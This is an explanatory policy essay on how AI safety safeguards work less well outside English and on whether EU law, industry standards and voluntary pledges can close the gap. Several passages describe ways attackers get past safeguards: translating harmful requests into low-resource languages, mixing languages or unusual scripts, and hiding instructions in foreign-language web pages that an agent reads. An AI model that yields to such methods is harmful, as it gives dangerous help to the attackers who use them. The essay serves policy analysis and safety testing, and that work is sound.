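# Uneven AI safety across languages: whether regulation and disclosure can keep pace

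## What uneven safety across languages is, and who regulates it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and handle risky questions carefully. This training works better in some languages than in others, and usually best in English.

In 2025, linguists tested how widely used AI models respond, in English and other languages, to someone who has chest pain, night sweats and weight loss but cannot see a doctor because they are undocumented. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that the models listed herbal remedies in every non-English run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes withheld the list in English, warning that the symptoms were serious and advising professional care, but it never did so in Pashto,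 Arabic or Kurdish.

English speakers were not reliably safe either, but they had a chance of a good answer that the others did not have. This case comes from a larger set of tests by Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies the human rights effects of technology. The resulting dataset, *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), holds 655 evaluations built on 120 prompts about migration and asylum. Native speakers graded answers in English alongside answers in Farsi, Arabic, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. Taraaz tested models in use in 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small), so the case illustrates a type of failure but does not show how often today's systems fail.

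Gemini sometimes had a safeguard in English that it lacked in Pashto. A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system from giving harmful output, whether developers train it into the model or add it as a filter around it. The language gap is the difference between how safely a system behaves in one language and in a reference language, usually English. Researchers often measure it with the unsafe response rate, the share of test prompts that get an answer graders judge harmful. If a model gave harmful answers to 3 prompts in 100 in English and to 15 in 100 in Pashto (invented figures), the gap would be 12 percentage points. Grading thousands of answers by hand in a dozen languages is slow, so many teams use an automated judge, a language model that marks another model's answers as safe or unsafe. These judges miss some problems. In the asylum tests, the linguists flagged 241 disparities in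 tone and empathy, and the judge found 159.

Safety gaps tend to be widest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train on. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, gives Swahili and Burmese as examples, and both have tens of millions of speakers.

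### Two kinds of harm

The person with chest pain was an ordinary user, not someone trying to bypass safeguards. Such users get worse protection when they write in their own language, and they can hardly notice, because they never see the answer an English speaker would have got. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, cites a 2024 finding that when users had no ill intent, a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

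Answers that cause this kind of harm often look harmless. One Farsi answer in the asylum tests advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the refugee had fled. A filter that looks for slurs or bomb-making instructions would miss that answer.

Refusing is not always the safe answer, either. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examines how models respond to women who describe coercive control, a pattern of domination by a partner. It scores separately whether the model refused a harmful request and whether the reply helped the woman recognise what was happening to her. Catalan, French and Spanish scored worse than English on refusals but better on recognition. In Hindi and Chinese, most of the harm came from what models said when they complied with the request, which a count of refusals would miss. A regulator who looked only at refusal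 rates would prioritise the wrong languages for improvement.

The other harm comes from people who deliberately misuse a system and can choose whichever language suits them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The best-known early result is from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which showed that translation could defeat the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That result is dated, but developers still treat the general problem as open. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that people who seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons do not work only in English.

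These two harms call for testing in different ranges of languages. Harm to ordinary users grows with the number of people who use a system in a given language, so a provider can reasonably start with the largest languages and work down. For misuse, smaller languages matter too, because an attacker can use a language with few speakers as easily as any other. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers of testing, from full evaluation in priority languages to a minimum safety floor for low-resource ones, but it suggests broader language coverage for jailbreaks.

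The remedies can also conflict. A provider could block many attackers by having its model refuse every sensitive question in Pashto, but then the person with chest pain would get no answer.

### Where the gap comes from

AI safety is uneven across languages partly because many languages have little text to train on. According to Respond Crisis Translation, English makes up over 55% of internet content and the second most common language makes up 5%. A model trained on little Pashto handles Pashto less well, and is also worse at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones in that language. Schlaepfer also blames competition, which draws money and attention to a few leading models that their makers tune for a handful of dominant languages. He thinks the market is unlikely to correct this by itself.

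After this general learning, developers train the model for safety by showing it harmful requests with acceptable replies and rewarding it for the replies that graders prefer. Most of this material is in English. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members do this work, acknowledges that safety training is rarely done in other languages, and then only in a few high-resource ones. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that the research also centres on English. Researchers rarely study another language on its own, and those who work on English often don't state clearly which language their results cover. Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages, but unevenly.

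Many companies then add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Developers built many of these for English as well. Newer filters nominally cover many more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions PolyGuard, with 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, with 119. But much of the multilingual data behind them is machine-translated English safety data, which leaves out local threats and coded insults that have no English original. The number of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter works in any one of them.

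When a harmful answer reaches a user, the model, the filter, or both may have failed. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear which accounts for the weaker results outside English, and recommends that evaluators test the model and the finished product separately. Two recent experiments show each failure in isolation.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, recorded the internal state that each prompt produced in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They treat the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless English prompts as the English refusal signal. They then measured how far harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili moved the model in the direction of that signal, compared with harmless prompts in the same language. They report twelve results,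 one for each of three models in each of the four languages, all at one middle layer. With literal translations, eleven of the twelve were below 10% of the English signal, and six of those were negative, meaning that the prompts moved the model in the opposite direction. The exception was Swahili in the Llama model, at about 27%. No filter was involved, so any failure was in the model itself. But the study measured internal states rather than answers, so it doesn't show how often these models would have complied.

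In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani tested the filters separately from the chatbots. They collected chatbot answers to 30 asylum questions, asked in both English and Farsi, and had three filters score each answer twice against a written safety policy, once with the policy in English and once with the identical policy in Farsi. Only the policy's language changed, so the two scores should have matched. Scores from one filter, Glider, differed by two points or more on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. Another, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, switched between pass and fail in 10% to 21% of cases, averaged over three runs. The third filter's scores hardly changed, though Pakzad and Nissani suspect that this filter, FlowJudge, was simply lenient with everything. They had the resources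 to run Glider and FlowJudge only once, and some of the differences in Glider's scores may be chance.

### Who can be regulated, and by which rules

Who can fix a fault also depends on where it lies. For a chatbot that answers asylum seekers' questions, for example, a model provider such as Google or OpenAI builds the language model. A system provider, perhaps a small software firm, turns the model into a chatbot by adding its own instructions and filter. The deployer, such as an aid agency or immigration office, offers the chatbot to users. The model provider can retrain the model. The software firm usually cannot, but it can replace the filter or rewrite the policy it applies. The aid agency may only be able to have a linguist check the answers or decline to offer the service in Pashto. One company can also hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

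Three EU instruments apply to some of these actors. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postponed those rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. According to *Same violence, different answer*, a general consumer assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. However, the Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

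The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives these model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all of them, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk". The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. It can enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026, with a further year for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

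The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks to users' health, minors and fundamental rights, among other things, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list independent audits and data access for researchers among the further duties. They consider it unsettled whether the designation covers ordinary chat, in which the model does not search the web.

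It is hard to say which of these rules would cover the bad answer about chest pain. The assistant that gave it is probably not a high-risk system. If the model answered without a web search, the DSA may not apply. The safety chapter of the Code deals with large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and poor advice to one patient does not fit that description well. Someone who switches languages to get help with a weapon fits it much better. Current European law therefore seems to address misuse better than it addresses weaker protection for ordinary users, although the second harm may affect far more people.

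How much more the law should do depends on several disputed questions, including how large the safety gap between languages is and how long it will last. If each new generation of models narrows the gap without legal pressure, rules that name particular languages may be out of date before they take effect. But if the gap closes in French but not in Twi, waiting is a poor policy. People also disagree about whether law can react in time at all, since high-risk duties enacted in 2024 will start to apply at the end of 2027, to systems that their providers will have replaced several times. The sharpest disagreement is about publishing known gaps. If a list showed the languages in which a chatbot is least safe, Pashto speakers and the aid agencies that serve them would know to check its answers, but attackers would also know which language to try.

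## The case for legal duties that name languages

Rules on AI safety usually require companies to test their models or reduce risks without specifying in which languages. In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026), Sofia Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations but writes in a personal capacity, reports that the EU AI Act does not require high-risk systems to perform equally well in the languages of the people they serve. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's AI treaty don't address the question either. She concludes that no major jurisdiction could block a high-risk system for being reliable in one language but not in another. That may go too far, because a regulator could try to use a general duty of accuracy to do this, though it would have to argue that the duty applies, since none of these texts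 settles the point.

### Why a rule that ignores language favours English

The first argument for naming languages in law is that companies have little financial reason to make models safer in small languages, or in large ones whose speakers are poor. Making a model safer in a new language takes fluent annotators, test questions and reviewers, and much of the cost is the same whether the language brings in ten thousand paying users or ten million.

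Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, thinks the disadvantage also grows with time. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could happen. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, which is good only in languages those models already handle well. Developers also use automated judges to check whether a new version is better, and these judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages. Speakers of those languages may also pay more for the weaker product. Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and ChatGPT used many more tokens for the same content in non-Latin scripts.

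The gap may not widen. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) mentions notable gains by GPT-4o in several low-resource African languages, made without any law that named those languages. But these were gains in ability, and a model that writes better Hausa can also write more effective harmful answers in it.

If a law requires every provider to test its model for dangerous answers but does not mention language, the cheapest way to comply is to test in English, where most of the tests already exist. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, and that English dominates the public tests for weapons and cyber risks in particular. Peppin and colleagues found no prominent mention of safety across languages in the main international efforts of 2024, including the Seoul commitments that 16 companies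 signed and the EU's work on its Code of Practice. The voluntary New Delhi commitments of February 2026 do mention it.

Companies could publish results by language without a legal duty, but their record on voluntary reporting is poor. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models. Reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on some subjects, including bias. Bias is a wider subject than the language gap, but a company that reports less about bias is unlikely to volunteer its results by language.

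Even a company that claims multilingual testing may have less evidence than it thinks. Providers often cite datasets advertised as covering a dozen or more languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 such datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French, checking where the examples came from, how much annotators agreed and whether outsiders could obtain the data. Datasets that looked broad as a whole routinely had weak coverage of individual languages.

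*When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) cites an investigation before Kenya's 2022 elections in which Facebook approved advertisements with explicit hate speech in Swahili. Facebook also approved hate speech in English, so the case is better evidence of poor moderation in general than of a language gap.

Users can't punish weak safeguards by switching products, as customers would in an ordinary market, because the Pashto speaker with chest pain never sees the English answer. Peppin and colleagues describe such users as "unknowingly" exposed to harm. Professional buyers have little more information. According to MultiLingual's *Fewer Than You Think*, Meta markets one translation model as supporting over 200 languages and Google markets another as trained on 55 language pairs, but neither publishes a full table that would let a customer verify the claim.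 No EU or US rule requires one. These claims concern translation coverage rather than safety, but a clinic that wants a safe chatbot in Tigrinya has the same difficulty checking what it is buying.

Advocates want companies both to state which languages they cover and to test in them. Without tests, the statement could be mere marketing. If companies only had to test, they could choose convenient languages, and users would not know whether theirs was among them.

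### What the proposals would require

Not everyone who makes this argument asks for a law. Peppin and colleagues would only "encourage" providers to document their coverage, such as by listing the supported languages and reporting performance in each. They also propose reviewing published safety reports to record which languages do and don't have safeguards. They warn that "supported" is ambiguous. Web text contains many languages, so almost every large model has been trained on some of each. It is more useful to know how much deliberate work went into a language and how the model scored on safety tests in it. Governments could then run their own tests in the languages a company says it supports.

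All 16 authors listed Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, as their affiliation. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it would look good in any published table of language coverage, and it might benefit from the public money for datasets and computing that the paper recommends. That is a reason to check whether other sources reach the same diagnosis. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), from Stanford HAI, a university institute, also describes a digital divide between languages and sets out ways to increase investment.

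Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, are more concerned with who does the testing, and want evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some companies already give researchers access, but they choose which researchers get it. Where a company tests its own model, Bhatia and colleagues want it to publish detailed results periodically and report improvements to the communities that helped.

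Bhatia and colleagues also distrust translated tests. A set of health questions from a country where tuberculosis is rare may contain nothing about tuberculosis, and translating it into an Indian language won't add the questions that Indian patients ask. A provider could translate an English test into Tagalog, pass it, and meet a legal duty to test in Tagalog without learning whether its chatbot gives sound advice on reproductive health in the Philippines. Writing a suitable test takes local experts and costs more. Bhatia and colleagues do not say that a statute should impose all this, and companies could do much of it by changing their own policies.

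Schlaepfer wants governments to use what they already control. Testing before release is becoming routine, and he thinks it should include checks for weaknesses in particular languages. Public bodies could make investment in multilingual capacity a condition of their contracts. Archives, public broadcasters and cultural institutions could reserve material that developers want for training for companies that commit to better performance and safety in the language concerned. AI labs already sign licensing agreements with media companies, so the idea has a commercial precedent.

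Governments can use procurement and data access as leverage without waiting for an AI law. But bargaining power is uneven. Norwegian is backed by a rich state and well-kept archives, and many languages have neither. Schlaepfer proposes that language communities form coalitions, since they all want much the same thing from developers.

In 2024, while the Code of Practice was still under consultation, Kanepajs and colleagues proposed that the EU require providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report how capable their models are in the 24 official EU languages and how well they resist jailbreaks in every natural language. The EU's AI Office would have enforced this, with help from outside auditors with more access to the models than ordinary users have.

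The proposal set no pass mark, because no authoritative test existed. Kanepajs and colleagues expected a pass mark to follow, much as EU rules on disclosing emissions came before tighter limits. They pointed to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language. But they said linguistic inclusion is a legal requirement for state institutions, so companies would need a separate rule. They also acknowledged that regulators might lack capacity and that companies might practise "checkbox compliance" without making anything safer.

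Olofsson's 2025 article goes furthest. Under its proposal, companies would have to disclose accuracy and safety figures for every language a system claims to support. A model that fell below a minimum standard would not be approved for uses such as content moderation or civic information, and governments would refuse to buy systems that had not proved reliable in the language the public uses. A minimum standard can take a service away from people who have few alternatives. Olofsson limits this harm by applying the standard only to high-stakes uses, where a wrong answer may well be worse than none.

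Her later article complicates the plan. In it, she warns against treating benchmark scores as proof of inclusion. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still give unreliable health advice in Yoruba. She wants language communities to have real authority over data about their languages. If she is right, a safety figure for Yoruba is of little use unless Yoruba speakers helped decide what counts as safe.

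### What the UN Dialogue said about languages

Schlaepfer addressed his proposals to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. One of its four thematic clusters had the word "linguistic" in its title, along with "social", "economic", "ethical", "cultural" and "technical".

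In the automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Rasheed Khan, session co-chair and co-founder of the company Yellow.ai, asked how AI could reflect low-resource and indigenous languages. He thought the world had enough principles but lacked practical mechanisms. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, described something close to such a mechanism, although he presented it as education policy. He said Estonia is too small to build its own platform, so it worked with OpenAI and Google, which made a special one for Estonian schools. A small country can evidently get large developers to adapt a product, at least when it can offer them the users in a national school system.

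Other contributions supported linguistic diversity without proposing duties for providers. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, said in a statement published by ITU that AI must strengthen linguistic diversity. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, recommended open-source AI that countries could adapt to their own languages and cultures. It also asked for regulation that lets each country find its own approach, which is in tension with a single worldwide rule on languages.

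Five civil society coalitions came closer to a legal duty. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they called for localised evaluations and for mandatory performance thresholds in clinical, judicial and social protection settings. But they described these thresholds as "demographic". Demographic thresholds compare groups of people, so they would catch a language gap only if someone defined the groups by language.

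The official outcome contained less. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: the promise of AI and its wide-ranging implications, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. None of these is a duty to test by language, and the word "linguistic" occurs only once, in a list of the kinds of implications AI has. Schlaepfer had not expected the Dialogue to negotiate terms with developers, only to build alliances for doing so. The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

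### Which of 7,000 languages a duty could cover

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and no law can require thorough testing in all of them. Advocates of naming languages largely accept this limit, which is the basis for the hardest objection to their position. Schlaepfer calls it unrealistic to expect the Dialogue to raise capacity in even most languages.

Finding qualified reviewers is a bigger obstacle to multilingual testing than computing. Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on model access to put 200 prompts to each of five leading models in each of 24 languages. But they used Google Translate for the prompts and an automated judge for the answers. When they checked the 19 supposedly harmful prompts that had got past the models' safeguards in Latvian, they found that translation had made two of them harmless. Careful testing needs fluent people, and for questions about weapons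 the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers who also know the technical field. Some languages may have hardly anyone who qualifies, so a workable duty needs a way to choose which languages it covers.

The simplest legal duty is to hold a company to its own advertising, as Olofsson proposes. A company that offers its product in Swahili should be able to show that the product is safe in Swahili. But the company chooses which languages to advertise, so it can list fewer and go on serving the same people. Peppin and colleagues cite Mistral, which claimed support for only a handful of languages while speakers of many others relied heavily on its models.

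A threshold based on the number of users would close that loophole. The DSA already uses one to single out the largest services. A much lower threshold for each language would apply regardless of what the company advertised. A chatbot's operator could count users by language fairly easily because it receives their messages, but a developer that releases a model for others to download could not. Also, if a chatbot is bad at Twi, few people will use it in Twi, and the language may never reach the threshold that would trigger testing.

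A duty based on official status would not depend on counting users, so it would protect speakers of Irish and Maltese however few of them used a product. By the figures in Kanepajs and colleagues, around 85 million people in the EU have as their mother tongue an official language that makes up 1% or less of a large collection of web text. But in the EU the duty would do nothing for speakers of Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish, the groups covered by the asylum tests. Kanepajs and colleagues suggested a later extension to more than 60 national and regional languages, which would still leave out most languages of recent migrants. In much of Africa the official language is English, French or Portuguese, so a provider could meet the duty without testing any African language.

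Each of these methods leaves out different languages, so a law could combine them and apply the duty to any language that meets at least one of the three conditions. The law would then protect the Maltese speaker because Maltese is an official language, and the Arabic speaker because Arabic has enough users.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) selects languages differently, for safety benchmarks rather than for law. It sorts them into four groups, from "fully ready" to "foundational support needed", based on how much text a language has, how well models perform in it, how many people speak it and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. Only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages can reach the upper three groups: the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, a widely used translation test, and Nigerian Pidgin. The rest go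 straight into the lowest group.

This makes sense as a timetable, since nobody can run a good test without speakers, data and a model that understands the questions. But it would be perverse as a permanent limit on a legal duty, because regulators would protect the languages that are easiest to test and leave the people with the weakest safeguards without a claim.

None of these ways of choosing languages works well for deliberate misuse, since attackers can use any language. Kanepajs and colleagues therefore wanted jailbreak reports to cover all natural languages, though they acknowledged that complete testing might be infeasible. A regulator could instead make spot checks, drawing a few languages from a long list without telling the provider in advance. Spot checks would miss many weaknesses, but a provider that did not know which languages would be tested would have a reason to work on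 all of them.

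## The case for general duties and voluntary standards

Any list of languages leaves some out, and attackers can use those. Some people therefore argue that the law should name no languages and should state only the required result, for instance that a model must not help anyone build a weapon. Codes and technical standards would specify the languages and tests, because experts can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. The general duty would still apply in every language, including Twi.

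### How the Code of Practice could reach other languages

The EU's Code of Practice is a good test of this argument, because its rules on testing and safeguards are fairly detailed and never mention language. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial online copy of the final text.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Evaluators who don't try hard enough may conclude that a model can't help with a weapon when it can. Companies that sign the Code must therefore at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test how well their safeguards work under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to consider how far anyone has already got round them. Measure 5.1 requires the safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" under that pressure, so a company that finds a weakness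 and doesn't fix it has not done enough.

An official at the EU's AI Office could derive a duty to test in other languages from these words. Suppose the risk is that a small group wants help producing a nerve agent. Anyone in the group can use a free translation service, so translation is one of the means that the provider has to match. It is also a known technique, which Yong, Menghini and Bach used to get past GPT-4's safeguards in 2023. A model that refuses a question in English but answers it in Twi is not protected against it. The official could also cite a recital in which the signatories accept that the Code should be read in the light of its purpose because AI develops so quickly.

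A provider could dispute this reading. The Code's glossary describes elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, and the examples in Appendix 3.2 include better tools and extra training but not translation. Because models usually perform worse in low-resource languages, the provider could also argue that testing a version with few safeguards in English already shows the most an attacker could get. That argument is reasonable for capability, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may miss technical knowledge found mainly in other languages. It does not address Appendix 3.3, because safeguards can fail in Twi even if the model is less capable in that language.

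But Appendix 3.3 has its own loopholes. How broadly and deeply a provider must test its safeguards depends on how much its case for the model's safety relies on them. A provider that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous can test them lightly. The appendix also sets no minimum number of languages for these tests, so a provider could try jailbreaks only in English, French and Mandarin, and an official would have to show why that was not enough.

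Much would depend on "state of the art", the minimum standard for these evaluations. The glossary in Zacherl's copy defines it as the forefront of research, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that providers accept as best. Providers therefore can't lower the standard by all testing in English. As researchers develop better multilingual tests, the duty becomes stricter without anyone amending the Code, whereas a list of languages in a statute would stay the same until legislators changed it.

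The AI Office could also make the duty clearer by issuing a short guidance note that requires jailbreak tests to include low-resource languages, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. Under Measure 7.3, providers must give the Office all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a tenth of the prompts were in languages other than English, all five samples would be in English more than half the time, but the Office can ask for more.

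Ordinary users would gain less from this reading. The Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including risks to non-discrimination. A regulator could argue that worse health advice in Pashto is large-scale discrimination. But the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also give bad medical advice.

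### Why the science may be too young for a statute

Even a legislator who wants multilingual testing may not know what to require, because the methods are still changing. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief describes how companies are beginning to test for weapons and cyber risks in other languages and how much remains unsettled.

The brief's three tiers of testing are only an outline. Evaluators would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. A middle tier would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get the safety floor and some research funding. The brief doesn't assign any language to a tier or say what the floor would include, so a legislator could not copy the scheme into law as written.

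Testing a fixed list of languages doesn't cover every attack. Attackers can mix two languages in one prompt or write a language in an unusual script, and filters trained mostly on text in a single language may miss both. Attackers can also hide instructions in a foreign-language web page that an AI agent reads and then follows. If a law required tests in Hindi and in English, a provider could pass both and remain vulnerable to Hindi typed in Latin letters with English words mixed in. A standards body could add that attack to its tests soon after someone discovered it.

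Like Bhatia and colleagues, the Forum distrusts translated tests and prefers ones that native speakers write from scratch. It cites a challenge organised by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages and succeeded over 1,000 times. Local conditions also affect weapons risks. An answer about obtaining biological materials may be much less useful in a country that controls them strictly than in one that doesn't. To judge how much a model helps, evaluators also need to know what an attacker could have found by searching the web in the same language. The Forum lists these comparisons among the work still to do.

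It also recommends that evaluators report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the graders disagreed. A single average can hide a serious weakness. If a model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts in nine languages and 40% in a tenth (invented figures), its average unsafe response rate would be just under 6%. Evaluators should check automated judges separately in each language before relying on them, because in Singapore-led joint testing the judges' ratings differed markedly from those of human experts in several languages.

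The Forum says high-risk test questions should stay private, partly because they can contain details useful to an attacker. Every translator, translation service and grading platform that handles them adds another way they could leak. Export-control laws may also prevent some foreign reviewers from seeing them. Published questions lose their value once they get into training data, and translating a leaked English test doesn't restore that value. The Forum therefore expects evaluators to replace their tests regularly. A statute that prescribed a particular test would make this harder.

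AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI testing consortium MLCommons, shows how a standard can grow without legislation. The Forum notes that it covers 12 areas of harm in Chinese, French and English, and that MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. But these are all large languages, and the list omits Pashto, Twi and Hausa. The people who write standards can neglect the same languages that companies do.

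The brief does not bind the Forum's members, but regulators can still use it. Because an industry body has now recommended broad language coverage for jailbreak tests, a provider can hardly claim that testing only in English is the state of the art under the Code.

### Microsoft's case for "outcome-oriented" rules

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper on an earlier version of the Code, makes a similar case against detailed rules. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH submitted it to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Germany's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

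In its paper, Microsoft asked for measures that were "more outcome-oriented" and less prescriptive. It objected to a proposal that providers commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours, arguing that this would lock in current ways of assessing risk and give companies less reason to develop better ones, such as tools that automate red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It wanted the Code to refer to technical standards for the details of security where possible. It also argued that reporting every six months on whether companies were following their safety frameworks would take engineers away from safety work. The final Code requires an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months.

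Microsoft would benefit from lighter rules, and the paper doesn't discuss languages, but its reasoning applies to them. If the EU had written the methods of Kanepajs and colleagues into law in 2024, providers might still be using machine-translated prompts and an automated judge to comply, even though the Forum now advises against relying only on translated tests or on judges that nobody has checked in the language concerned.

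This is a good reason not to fix test methods in law, but a law could name languages without fixing the methods, for example by requiring providers to test in every official EU language by the best means available at the time. To reject that too, supporters of general duties have to show that naming languages is itself harmful. Their best argument is probably that few reviewers know both the language and the weapons, so a provider that must use their time on every official language has less of it for a language that attackers are more likely to use. This argument is much weaker for everyday medical or legal questions, where attackers hardly matter and more people can judge the answers.

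Rules about outcomes also depend on someone measuring the outcomes, preferably someone outside the company. In its paper, Microsoft opposed requiring companies to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and preferred other routes, including bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In Zacherl's copy of the final Code, providers must normally use independent external evaluators. These evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, but the Code doesn't require them to know any particular language, so a qualified team might have no one who can read an answer in Hausa.

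### What companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026, AI developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary pledge that mentions languages. They signed it at India's AI Impact Summit, the fourth in an international series. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

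The signatories promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test AI across languages and cultures. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* quotes the main part of the second promise, to "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". Companies should also work with local organisations to develop tests for under-represented languages.

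The wording gives companies a lot of freedom. Each can choose its own subset, and Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) reports that companies also keep flexibility over tools and evaluation methods. The quoted words refer to "capabilities", not safeguards. A company could test whether its model writes fluent Tamil without checking whether it refuses dangerous requests in Tamil, and still claim with some justification to have kept its promise. Singh and colleagues point out that the governments' separate declaration at the summit did not contain the word "safety", unlike the declarations from the three earlier summits.

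This kind of freedom has some value while nobody knows which tests work best. One company might pay native speakers to write new questions while another develops better automated judges, and each could learn from the other's results if both published them.

The clearest follow-up so far has come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a voluntary scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk. According to The Asia Group, signatories should report progress through channels such as this one. The new version of the OECD's form has a checkbox for multilingual and cross-cultural evaluation, based on the New Delhi promise, with a space for details. Companies don't have to give results or list the languages they tested. In April 2026, Bhatia and colleagues warned that the commitments could become a "box-checking exercise", and a company could now complete this section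 by ticking the box and writing a sentence.

As of early December 2026, no signatory seems to have published a report on how it is keeping the multilingual promise, but some have done work that fits it. The Asia Group's list of announcements made around the summit includes evaluations by Anthropic with three Indian partners, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who explained which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. The commitments call for this kind of local cooperation, although Bhatia and colleagues don't present Samiksha as a response to them.

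Much remains to be done. A Microsoft Research survey, which Bhatia and colleagues also cite, found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test set.

### Whether promises without penalties can work

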